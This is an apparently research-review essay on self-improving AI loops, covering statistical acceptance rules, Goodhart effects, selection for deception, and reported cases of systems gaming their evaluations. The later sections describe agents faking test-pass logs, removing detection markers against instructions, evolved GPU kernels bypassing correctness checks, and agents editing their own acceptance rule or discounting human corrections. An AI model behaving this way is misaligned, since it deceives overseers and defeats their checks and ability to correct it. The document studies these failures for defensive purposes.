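A self-modifying system can also move from one family of predictors to another. Wang and colleagues therefore look at every family $H$ that some sequence of accepted changes could lead to, and put all their predictors into one set:

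$$G_{reach} = \bigcup_{H \text{ reachable}} H$$

The 2025 version of the paper stated its condition for each reachable family separately, while the revised version uses the combined set. The change matters for harnesses because a loop that can switch to any program can fit anything, even though each fixed program is a family of one with a VC dimension of 0.

### Where the guarantee ends

The theorem concerns learning guarantees that hold for any distribution of data. Such a guarantee gives how many examples are enough, with high probability, to get within a chosen distance of the best predictor in the family. Wang and colleagues prove that these guarantees still hold under self-modification if and only if the VC dimension of the whole reachable set is bounded.

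Polynomials of unlimited degree show what goes wrong without a complexity limit. Suppose a learner gets 1,000 examples drawn from 2,000 points, each labelled by a coin toss. Some polynomial of degree 1,999 labels all the points correctly, but the learner has seen at most half the labels and can only guess the rest, so its expected error is at least 25%. More examples don't help, because the same argument works whenever there are twice as many points as examples.

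Yet each step towards that situation can look like a gain. A polynomial of degree 6 can match any polynomial of degree 5, so raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to the training data and usually improves it. If the loop accepts every such step, the degree and the VC dimension have no upper limit.

Wang and colleagues' proof that an agent would keep adding capacity assumes that its utility includes a bonus for capacity, so growth raises utility even when the fit stays the same. Few designers would add such a bonus, and a complexity penalty does the opposite. For an ordinary score, the theorem shows the harm unlimited growth would do but does not prove that such growth will happen.

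Losing the guarantee also doesn't mean that the system will fail. Coin-toss labels are a worst case, and very large networks often generalise well on real data, which Wilson explains in terms of compressible solutions. The 2025 version of the paper replied that repeated expansion builds up risk that "no implicit bias can reliably rescue". The revised version claims only that such a bias provides no general guarantee, which is all the theorem supports.

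The same boundary applies when an agent edits its architecture or training procedure, because only the set of predictors it can end up with matters. Limits on separate components may not bound that set. For example, capping the length of each tool achieves little if the agent can add any number of tools.

Too little capacity can also prevent learning. A learner with $N$ memory states can output at most $N$ different thresholds, so it can't learn an arbitrary threshold among all the whole numbers, even though the family of such thresholds has a VC dimension of 1.

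### The margin-plus-cap rule

Wang and colleagues' rule, which they call Two-Gate, adopts a candidate $c$ in place of the incumbent $b$ if

$$\hat R_V(c) \le \hat R_V(b) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau) \quad \text{and} \quad B(c) \le K(m)$$

$\hat R_V$ is the average loss on a validation set, such as the share of cases answered wrongly, so lower is better. $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest error expected in that estimate, and $\tau$ is an extra margin. $B(c)$ is a computable upper bound on the VC dimension of the candidate's family. $K$ stood for a complexity measure in the general formula at the start, but here it is the cap, which may rise with the number $m$ of training examples. The designer must fix the capped family and the thresholds before looking at the validation data.

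The proof uses a standard result about families of bounded VC dimension. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the validation loss of every predictor in the capped family is within $\varepsilon_V$ of its true loss $R$, for all of them at once. When that holds, an adopted candidate satisfies

$$R(c) \le \hat R_V(c) + \varepsilon_V \le \hat R_V(b) - \varepsilon_V - \tau \le R(b) - \tau$$

The candidate's score may overstate its quality by up to $\varepsilon_V$, and the incumbent's may understate its quality by the same amount. The rule therefore requires the candidate to outscore the incumbent by at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$, so that the true gain is at least $\tau$.

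This is also why the loop can reuse one validation set. Before the loop begins, the bound already covers every candidate in the capped family, including a tenth candidate that the proposer writes after studying the results of the first nine. The Occam bound allows reuse for the same reason. ZayxShawn limits the error only for each candidate, not for the whole run. Wu and colleagues cover a whole run but need valid new evidence for every test.

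Every adoption lowers the true loss by at least $\tau$, so the number of adoptions is at most

$$\frac{R(h_0) - R^\star}{\tau}$$

where $h_0$ is the starting predictor and $R^\star$ is the lowest loss possible under the cap. A system that starts with a loss of 0.40, could reach 0.10 and has a margin of 0.01 can make at most 30 changes.

None of this guarantees that the loop finds improvements. A loop that rejects everything never adopts a bad change, and it satisfies the theorem.

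### What the rule requires in numbers

With all constants set to one, the estimation error is roughly

$$\varepsilon_V = \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for $n$ validation cases. The table gives the required lead $2\varepsilon_V$ for 95% confidence, before the margin $\tau$ is added.

| Validation cases | Capacity 5 | Capacity 50 | Capacity 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.89 | 2.30 | 7.09 |
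| 200 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 3.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Losses lie between 0 and 1, so no candidate can lead by more than 1. With a capacity of 50 and 10,000 cases, a candidate must lead by about 0.15 plus the margin to pass. With 40 cases, no candidate can lead by enough to pass. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses at most 200 tasks, which would also be too few.

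These figures are optimistic. A textbook form of the bound that keeps the constants and logarithms requires a lead of 1.06 for a capacity of 50 and 10,000 cases, so the rule would reject everything at that size too.

Reusing the validation set also makes the limit on adoptions much tighter than the formula above gives, because each adoption has to lower the recorded validation loss by the full lead, not just by $\tau$. If the recorded loss starts at 0.40 and each adoption has to lower it by about 0.156, the loop can adopt at most two changes in total. It is certain to adopt a candidate only if the true gain is at least $4\varepsilon_V + \tau$, about 0.30 here, because the errors may also work against the candidate.

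In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang and colleagues suggest setting the cap in proportion to the available data. If the validation set grows at the same rate, the required lead never shrinks. It can shrink only if the cap grows more slowly than the data.

### Experiments with small models

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic yes-or-no data. In one experiment, the agent raised the degree of a polynomial classifier step by step, up to 30, using 150 training cases, 60 validation cases and 1,000 test cases. They flipped a random 35% of the labels. They compared Two-Gate with a "destructive" rule that accepts any increase in capacity unless training loss rises. The destructive rule rarely stops the degree from increasing, because a higher-degree polynomial can always reproduce a lower-degree one.

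Even this toy experiment is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The capacity cap was 31, the VC dimension of a degree-30 polynomial in one variable. If capacity is counted that way, the cap never rejected anything, and the two rules differed only in the margin. With a constant of 1 in the VC bound, the formula above would require a lead of about 1.5, which no model could achieve. The experiment used a constant of 0.10, which lowers the required lead to 0.15. The rule can then accept a change in principle, but the proof's 95% no longer applies. Flipped labels also keep every predictor's error at 35% or more, so a model that starts by guessing can gain at most 15 percentage points. The experiment can illustrate how a margin stops harmful growth, but it gives little evidence about steering a long series of improvements.

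A second experiment kept the model family fixed and limited the amount of training instead. For suitably smooth losses, Wang and colleagues bound the expected gap between test and training loss by

$$\frac{C}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the size of training step $t$, $m$ is the number of training examples and $C$ is a constant. Their rule stopped training once the step sizes added up to 2.5, while the alternative ran for all 50,000 steps. If the step size stays at its initial 0.01, the limit is reached after 250 steps.

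Published agent loops work with far less evidence than the theorem requires. *Two-Timescale Self-Evolution for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent called PACE, unrelated to ZayxShawn's test of the same name. It compares each edited version of its solver with the current one on 12 validation samples, so one sample changes the score by 8.3 points.

Testing on fresh items is a more practical substitute for the bound over a whole family. *TAME* (2026) compared rules for accepting edits to a prompt, with 15 runs per rule and 50 decisions per run. One rule kept any edit that scored better on a reused set of 200 items per category. The others tested each edit on 100 fresh items per category and required a margin of two standard errors. The reused set overstated the gain, especially when the editor could see the set. But the rule that used it also produced the largest real gain,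 0.44, compared with 0.40 for a rule that required the margin on the average score and 0.34 for a stricter version anchored to the incumbent. So a strict rule can reduce the real gain even when its margin is a fraction of what the theorem requires.

### A penalty can act as a cap

A fixed cap limits complexity regardless of the scores. A penalty also limits total growth under one condition, though it seems weaker because a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty for any growth. The derivation below is the author's own, not Wang and colleagues'.

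Let the score be $S = q - \lambda k$, where quality $q$ lies between 0 and 1, $k$ is the complexity, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit. Suppose each version gets one score, which the loop records and never measures again, and a candidate has to beat the incumbent's recorded score. After $T$ adoptions, the scores satisfy $S_T > S_{T-1} > \dots > S_0$, so

$$q_T - \lambda k_T > q_0 - \lambda k_0$$

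$$k_T - k_0 < \frac{q_T - q_0}{\lambda} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

At the earlier penalty of 0.02 per thousand lines, the harness can grow by less than 50,000 lines in total, however long the loop runs. If the starting quality is 0.5, the limit is 25,000. These limits hold even if the recorded scores are wrong, as long as the scores stay fixed and lie between 0 and 1.

The limit disappears if the loop measures both versions again in every round. The incumbent's new score can be lower than the one that got it adopted, so the inequalities from successive rounds no longer link together. Suppose every version solves half of all tasks, each edit adds 1,000 useless lines, and each comparison uses 40 new tasks. One extra success adds 0.025 to the score, more than the penalty of 0.02, so a candidate is adopted if it solves just one more task than the incumbent. As in the earlier example of equal candidates,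 this happens about 46% of the time. After 200 rounds, the harness has grown by about 91,000 lines, and it will keep growing.

The chain also breaks if the penalty changes during the run, as in Poli and McPhee's method, or if an archive admits candidates without comparing them with anything. A cap still holds in all these cases. Fixed scores, however, bring back the winner's curse, since one lucky result can block better candidates for the rest of the run. A designer who wants fresh measurements therefore has good reason to use a cap, even a high one, alongside the penalty.

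### Data and capacity

Wang and colleagues' proof assumes that training and validation cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Bug reports from the same project are not independent, and the distribution changes when users bring different work to an agent as it gets better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that changing or interactively collected data would need different statistical tools.

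The cap also needs a computable bound on capacity. In theory, a harness has one, because a family of $2^L$ programs has a VC dimension of at most $L$. Limiting the harness's length in bits therefore limits capacity, provided the language model and tools stay fixed. But the bound is very large, at about 500,000 for a harness of 30,000 tokens if the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

The true capacity may be much lower but is still large. If an answer takes 20 tokens, the same harness can store 1,500 answers, so its VC dimension could be at least 1,500. Even at this lower figure, a lead of 0.10 requires about 600,000 validation cases. Better mathematics can't remove that requirement as long as the guarantee has to cover every harness under the cap and every distribution of tasks.

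A guarantee based on the number of candidates can be easier to meet than one based on their capacity. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) tests each proposed change on cases where it should help, cases chosen to refute it and cases that might regress. Its guarantee divides the allowed error among the hypotheses. For a list of 1,000 harnesses fixed before anyone draws the tasks, an ordinary bound of this type requires a lead of 0.33 on 200 tasks, which is demanding but possible. But a language model that writes its next harness after reading the last results isn't choosing from a fixed list, so designers would need fresh tasks or a bound that covers every harness it could write.

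### When the system can edit the rule

The guarantee holds only while the rule stays unchanged. Suppose a candidate fixes a common bug and also sets the rule's margin to zero. If the fix is good enough, the loop adopts both changes under the current rule, and from then on it accepts candidates that score higher only by luck.

An edit that changes only the margin doesn't change the agent's answers, so its validation lead is zero and Two-Gate rejects it, whether the new margin is better or worse. To judge such an edit, the loop needs a second rule for comparing acceptance rules. If the system can edit that rule too, the loop needs a third, and so on. The regress ends only at a rule the system can't change, or at a standard it uses to judge all changes, including changes to the standard itself.

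Schmidhuber's Gödel machine takes the latter route, since it requires the same kind of proof before rewriting its own proof searcher. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) studies agents that can change their future goals, and finds self-modification harmless only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judges the future by its future goals could prefer goals that are easy to satisfy.

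Test scores are a poor substitute for that kind of foresight. A margin's value becomes clear only over many later adoptions, so comparing two margins means comparing whole runs. If each run cost $22,000, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench did, ten runs with each margin would cost about $440,000.

Most systems are therefore built so that they can't change some part of the rule. In Zhang and colleagues' Hyperagents, that part is the evaluator, although a revised search step takes effect the next time the loop calls it, as *Beneath the Surface* describes. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a separate gate agent, which the optimising agent doesn't control, decides whether to accept each edit. It rejects edits that copy failed questions and their answers into the harness, or that add more than a set number of examples to a file. The limit on examples resembles a cap, but the system then picks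 the version with the best validation score without requiring a margin. The check also relies partly on a language model's judgement, which may be wrong in ways that no VC bound covers.

A follow-up position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), argues that an editable rule can make an agent harder to correct while it still behaves well. For example, an agent could reduce the weight that its updates give to human corrections and leave the weight on task reward alone. Its test results might even improve, but later corrections would change it less and less. The paper calls an agent teachable if it can still learn from correction after any series of permissible changes, meaning changes that the agent's own decision layer or an external lock allows. If the agent can edit its decision layer, only the external lock helps, because the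 agent can change what the decision layer allows.

Designers can also invalidate the guarantee. If nothing passes and the team then lowers the margin, it has used the validation results to choose its threshold, and the proof no longer covers later selections. Teams will often be tempted to do this, because the rule rejects nearly everything at realistic sample sizes.

### Improvement in what?

Even with perfect data, a small family and a rule that nobody can edit, the theorem guarantees only a lower loss, not progress on the intended property. The 40-token instruction to overwrite the test file, from the earlier comparison of edits, fits under almost any complexity limit. If future tasks have the same weakness, an agent with that instruction has a true loss of zero in the theorem's sense, and more validation cases would only make its adoption more certain.

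## Why does selection favour the score over the property it stands for?

A loop adopts the candidate with the best score, which is often not the candidate with the most of the intended property. Some of this gap appears even when nothing in the system cheats. Its size depends on how the score errs and on how far earlier selection has already changed the candidates. (Worked figures in this part without a named source are the author's own arithmetic.)

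### Half of the winner's lead

Suppose each candidate's score $M$ is its true value $G$ plus an error $\xi$:

$$M = G + \xi$$

The score's two parts, true value and error, are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with equal variance. With the standard deviation of true value as the unit, the score's standard deviation is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41 units. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 score standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.5 units. Half the variation in scores comes from error, so on average half of this lead does too, and the winner's true value is only about 1.8 units above the mean.

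Selection still helps. Selecting by a perfect score would yield a candidate 2.5 above average, so the flawed score achieves about 70% of the possible gain. With 10,000 candidates, the winner's score rises to 5.4 and its true value rises to 2.7, which widens the gap between them.

The error can include overfitting as well as luck, so repeated runs would not close the whole gap.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this effect as the easiest kind of proxy failure to beat, using Bayes' rule. The correction multiplies each candidate's lead over the average by the share of score variance that comes from differences in true value. It can change the winner only if some scores are more reliable than others. For example, if true values have mean 0 and variance 1, a candidate with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an expected true value of 1.5, while one with a score of 2.4 and an error variance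 of 0.25 has 1.9.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that true value and error are independent. In the normal case, they show that candidates scoring above a high threshold $m$ have an expected true value of about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

where $a$ is the variance of true value, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the fraction is one half whatever the covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true value varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, each extra point of score goes with a loss of a quarter point in true value. This could happen if the edits that most impress a grader also tend to weaken the agent.

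### When large errors are common

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for independent errors with a heavy tail and true value with a sufficiently lighter one. As the selection threshold rises, the selected candidates' scores climb without limit, but their expected true value returns to the average for all candidates. If the errors' tail is instead lighter than any exponential and true value has no upper bound, their expected true value also grows without limit.

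The most likely explanation of a high score depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normal and the score is 6, a true value of 3 is 90 times less likely than one of 0, but it cuts the required error from 6 to 3, which makes the error about 730,000 times more likely. A high score is then good evidence of a high true value. If the errors instead follow a power law whose density falls with the fourth power of their size, and the score is 20, a true value of 3 cuts the required error from 20 to 17, which makes the error only 1.9 times more likely. That is too little to offset the factor of 90, so the winner is probably an ordinary candidate with a huge error.

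Strict selection can even reverse the link between score and true value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 with power-law errors, and found that the correlation turns negative among the top scorers. A candidate with a low true value needs a larger error to clear the threshold, and with power-law errors, the larger the error needed, the more it tends to overshoot. With a threshold of 5 and an error density that falls with the power 3.5, candidates who clear the threshold score 7.7 on average if their true value is 1, and 8.3 if it is 0.

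El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough limit on how strict selection can safely be with such errors. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.99 over all candidates, a loop should select at least the top 14%. Selecting only the top 1%, as in picking the best of 100, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how the winner's true value changes with the number of candidates when true value has an upper limit:

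| Error in the score | True value of the winner as candidates increase |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace (thicker, exponential tails) | Rises, then levels off below the maximum |
| Power law | Eventually returns to the average |
| Normal, but most variable for bad candidates | Can end below the average |

The last row matters for agents because a benchmark may measure a conventional harness accurately and a tangled one badly. The most extreme scores then come from tangled harnesses, even if the errors average out to zero. Lighter tails are not always safer. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse one case where large errors occur mostly at low true values. In that case, strict selection drives true value to its minimum, and a lighter tail makes it fall faster.

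A score that has worked so far may still fail later. In one simulation with a mildly heavy tail, Gui and colleagues found that true value kept rising up to 512 candidates, although the theory predicts that it will eventually return to the average. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until the loop tries around a thousand candidates.

Most agent benchmarks score between 0 and 1, which rules out unlimited errors. Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards among the ways to prevent the catastrophic case. But a bounded score can still have a rare flaw that decides which candidate is selected. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 contains an exploit that scores 1.0, while candidates without it never exceed 0.7. The top scorer contains the exploit about 10% of the time among 100 candidates, 63% of the time among 1,000, and almost always among 10,000. A designer who inspected the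 first 100 candidates would probably find no exploit.

### What real scorers look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks trained to predict human ratings, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. But earlier work had found that strong optimisation against reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in these models depend on quality, so the reassuring theorem about independent errors would not apply.

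Later measurements support this suspicion. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones. With normal scores, accuracy then rises at first and later falls. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

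$$n^\star = e^{r^2/2}, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

candidates, where $\mu$ is the mean score, $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, a lead of 1 in the mean lasts until about 7 candidates, and a lead of 2 until about 3,000.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One model was most accurate when it chose between two programs and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when it chose among 32. Three others did worse than random choice even with two programs. These models judged finished programs without running them, so a loop that runs tests may not have the same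 problem.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses picking the best of $n$ candidates from a fixed source. For a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails but excludes power laws, the winner's expected score can grow no faster than a power of $\log n$. The paper concludes that such selection avoids the severe failures possible in training. This protection weakens in a self-improvement loop because each winner changes the source of the next candidates.

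### How the covariance changes sign

The Price equation, used earlier to track program size, applies to any trait. If candidate $i$ has an amount $g_i$ of the intended property and breeds in proportion to its fitness $f_i$, the expected change in the average is

$$E[\Delta\bar g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,f)}{\bar f} + \sum_i p_i\delta_i$$

where $p_i$ is the candidate's share of the offspring and $\delta_i$ is the average difference between its offspring and itself. By the first term, selection raises the property only to the extent that the property covaries with the score among the candidates present. The second term is the proposer's contribution, which can be good or bad whatever the score measures.

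Suppose the score is the property plus a bonus from tricks. These are two invented populations from the same run:

| | Property | Bonus from tricks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Late | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Early on, candidates differ mostly in the property, and selection raises its average by 0.037 in one generation. Later they are all good, and most of the remaining variation in score comes from tricks that slightly damage the property. The covariance between score and property is then negative, so selection lowers the property's average by 0.002. A loop that always breeds from the top scorer would lower it much more, from 0.76 to 0.70.

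The scoring formula is the same in both populations. A designer who validated the score on early versions would have found a correlation of about 0.98 and had no reason to doubt the score. The designer has to measure the correlation again among current candidates, using evidence about the property other than the score itself.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

People usually group such failures under Goodhart's law, named after a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The examples below are invented.

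| Kind | What goes wrong | Example from a self-improvement loop |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error | The best of 100 harnesses wins partly because it happens to suit the benchmark's projects |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship fails | Shorter prompts work better while there is padding to cut, but selection for brevity goes on to remove instructions the agent needs |
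| Causal | Someone changes the proxy directly, without changing what it used to reflect | Agents that understand the code write more tests, so the proposer orders twenty tests per task, and the count rises but the understanding does not |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the choice of proxy | A proposer rewarded for score gains learns to write edits that a language-model grader overrates |

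Selecting once from a fixed pool can produce the first two effects. The causal kind requires someone to intervene, and the adversarial kind requires a second agent. A self-improvement loop can produce all four because its proposer reads results and designs edits to raise the score.

The remedies differ too. Shrinking the scores helps with regressional effects but not against a proposer that is trying to fool the grader. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate, because behaviour may change sharply with little warning. A designer can detect a causal effect by deliberately raising the proxy, for instance by ordering more tests, and checking whether the intended property improves.

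### A theory of programs that design their successors

A mathematical theory from April 2026 models self-improvement as evolution. Biological mutations are random and roughly reversible, so the theory replaces them with a branching tree of programs in which each program designs its own successors. Humans control only the fitness function, which determines how many offspring each program gets. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ in generation $t$, then

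$$y_m(t+1) = \sum_n Q_{mn} f_n\, y_n(t)$$

where $f_n$ is the fitness of program $n$ and $Q_{mn}$ is the share of its offspring that are program $m$.

A program's long-run success depends on its whole line of descent. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the total size of that line $s$ generations after starting with one unit of program $n$. When the limit exists, the lineage exponent is

$$\gamma_n = \lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

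This is the line's average growth factor per generation. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have 1, while another program and all its descendants have 2. After ten generations, the first line has a size of 3 and the second 1,024. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly judges an agent by its clade.

A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes the descendant's. Any line with a lower exponent than the original program's shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

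None of this makes fitness rise. Programs in the model last one generation unless they copy themselves. If every program designs successors slightly worse than itself, fitness falls each generation and there is nothing fitter to select. Requiring that a fixed share of each program's offspring be at least as fit as their parent puts a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can still swing up and down for ever.

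The theory guarantees convergence under a stronger condition called $\eta$-locking. At least a share $\eta$ of every program's offspring must be locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original and produce only copies of themselves. If reachable fitness also has a finite upper bound, average fitness converges to $f^*$, the highest level that programs in the tree can reach or approach. Almost the whole population then has fitness close to $f^*$.

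The proof compares growth rates, using a fitness level $a$ just below $f^*$. Locked copies with a fitness above $a$ grow by a factor of more than $a$ per generation. The rest of the population can't keep up, because every unlocked program above that level loses at least a share $\eta$ of its offspring to the locked group. If fitness has no upper bound, this argument fails, and programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers.

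Keeping old versions in an archive resembles locking, but the theorem doesn't cover existing agent loops. It assumes exact fitness values and a population large enough to eliminate the effects of chance, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run had noisy scores and 80 iterations. The maximum is also limited to what these programs can design, and it is a maximum of fitness rather than usefulness.

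### What happens to deception

The theory then splits fitness into two parts, $f = f_C + f_D$, where $f_C$ comes from real capability and $f_D$ from deceiving evaluators. Any level of one can occur with any level of the other, and the two are inherited independently. Under locking and bounded fitness, total fitness converges to its highest reachable value, which is the sum of the two parts' maxima. Neither part can make up for a shortfall in the other, so both converge to their reachable maximum.

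Suppose capability adds up to 1.0 to a system's score, deception adds up to 0.3, and each line of systems multiplies by its score every generation. A fully capable, honest line then stays the same size, while an equally capable line with maximum deception grows by a factor of 1.3. If they start at the same size, the deceptive line is 190 times as large after 20 generations. If deception adds only 0.01, the deceptive line still reaches that lead, but it takes about 530 generations.

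This result assumes that deception doesn't reduce capability. If it does, the outcome depends on whether deception adds more to fitness than the lost capability takes away. Suppose deception adds 0.30 to fitness but lowers capability by 0.10. The deceptive program still wins, by 1.20 to 1.00, and the population ends up both deceptive and less capable than it could be. If deception lowers capability by 0.40 instead, the honest program wins.

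Selection may still favour a little deception even when a lot of it would sharply lower a program's fitness. Suppose a program spends a share $d$ of its effort on impressing evaluators, and its fitness is the sum of $1-d$ from capability and $0.4\sqrt d$ from the impression it makes. Its fitness is 1 with no deception and 0.4 if it spends all its effort on deception. Fitness peaks at 1.04 when the share is 4%, because the first small deceptions add more to fitness than the lost capability takes away.

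Deception may also make programs worse at designing successors. A line of honest programs could then overtake a deceptive line in the long run, but it stays honest only if none of its descendants finds a way to raise its score by deception.

### When a complexity penalty removes deception

Deceptive behaviour may need extra code or instructions, which a complexity penalty would count. The following condition is the author's own derivation. Take an honest candidate with quality score $q$ and complexity $K$. A deceptive version gains $s$ in score, loses $\kappa$ through lower capability and adds complexity $k$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit, the honest version scores higher if

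$$q - \lambda K > q + s - \kappa - \lambda(K+k)$$

$$\lambda k > s - \kappa$$

If deception doesn't reduce capability, the complexity penalty removes it only when $\lambda k > s$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient, $k$ is the complexity that deception adds, and $s$ is the score gained from it.

The same penalty must not block honest improvements. An honest edit that gains $h$ and adds complexity $k_h$ passes only if $\lambda k_h < h$. When deception costs no capability, a suitable penalty therefore exists only if

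$$\frac{s}{k} < \frac{h}{k_h}$$

A complexity penalty can filter out deception only if deception adds less score per unit of complexity than honest work does. A 5,000-token routine for impressing a grader that raises the score by 0.05 adds 0.01 per thousand tokens. The honest debugging instructions in the earlier example add 0.067 per thousand, so a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens rejects the routine and keeps the instructions. The 40-token instruction to overwrite the test file adds 12.5 per thousand, so any penalty large enough to reject it would also reject the honest instructions.

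The range of suitable penalties also tends to narrow as honest gains shrink during a run. If deception is in a model's trained weights, it may add nothing to the measured complexity. Then $k$ is zero, and no penalty can remove the deception.

### Do objective criteria help?

The April 2026 theory suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as benchmark results, instead of human judgement. A program then gains nothing by misleading a person, so selection stops favouring that skill. According to the theory, programs could still game the score in other ways.

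*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that automatic checks such as unit tests cover little of what designers want, though people often assume they are hard to game. A check on the final answer gives the same mark to sound reasoning, a lucky guess and a fabricated argument. The survey also lists agents that rewrite tests or tamper with logs, neither of which requires deceiving a human.

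The theorem about deception also applies to these cases, because its proof does not depend on what the second part of fitness represents. If tampering with tests adds to fitness under the same conditions, selection drives tampering to its maximum. Changing the scorer changes which trick adds to the score and how much it can add. The change may still be worthwhile, since software can detect a changed test file more easily than a misleading explanation.

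Objective criteria also leave out properties that only people can judge, such as whether code is easy to understand. Selection no longer favours these properties directly, and it will erode them if they conflict with raising the score.

A designer could keep human judgement as a separate audit. If auditors only estimate how far the score has drifted from the intended property, and nobody uses their findings to choose candidates, selection doesn't reward fooling them. Once they can veto a candidate, the audit affects which versions survive and so becomes part of the fitness function.

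## How have evolving systems gamed their scores, and what stopped them?

If an audit or any other check can veto candidates, selection should start to favour whatever gets past it. Since 2025, several groups have described evolving systems that gamed their scores and the defences they tried. Few of them measured how much a defence helped, and fewer checked whether later candidates adapted to it. (Worked figures in this part without a named source are the author's own arithmetic.)

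Evolving systems were gaming their scores before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects fact-checked stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. Many had watched evolution subvert their intentions or expose unnoticed bugs in their code. These episodes rarely appeared in published papers because the researchers fixed the bug, refocused the experiment and moved on. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how often such episodes happen.

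### Markers that the agent could remove

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a company account of research by Zhang and colleagues, describes an agent that wrote a log showing its unit tests passing, although it had never run them. The log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent continued as if its changes had passed. Sakana AI lists this as reward hacking, the machine-learning term for gaming the score. That is debatable, because Zhang and colleagues graded the finished code with the benchmark's own tests, whose results a false log does not change.

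In the follow-up experiment, the researchers wanted agents that really used their tools, so they wrote a scoring function to detect made-up tool use and had the system evolve agents to score well on it. The function relied on markers the researchers had added to help it recognise made-up tool use. In many cases the system's changes addressed the problem, but in some it removed the markers instead, although the instructions explicitly forbade this. The function then had nothing to detect, and one of these agents got a perfect score.

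The researchers traced the perfect result back to the missing markers using the archive, which records every change. They could not have found this from the score alone. Sakana AI says this case was easy to detect but that preventing such attempts needs more work.

None of the acceptance rules described so far would have rejected this candidate. Its perfect score was not due to chance, it would have looked just as honest on fresh tasks, and removing the markers probably made its code shorter.

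### GPU code that skipped the correctness check

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. Each kernel was scored on its speed and had to pass a check that its output was correct. The company announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones.

Some of those results were bogus. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory. This let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana AI confirmed the flaw in a correction, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that such a system can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

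The AI CUDA Engineer made correctness a hard constraint, which is usually good advice, but such a constraint works only if the check that enforces it is reliable. Once kernels can skip the check, the system selects for speed alone and favors kernels that do no work, because those are the fastest.

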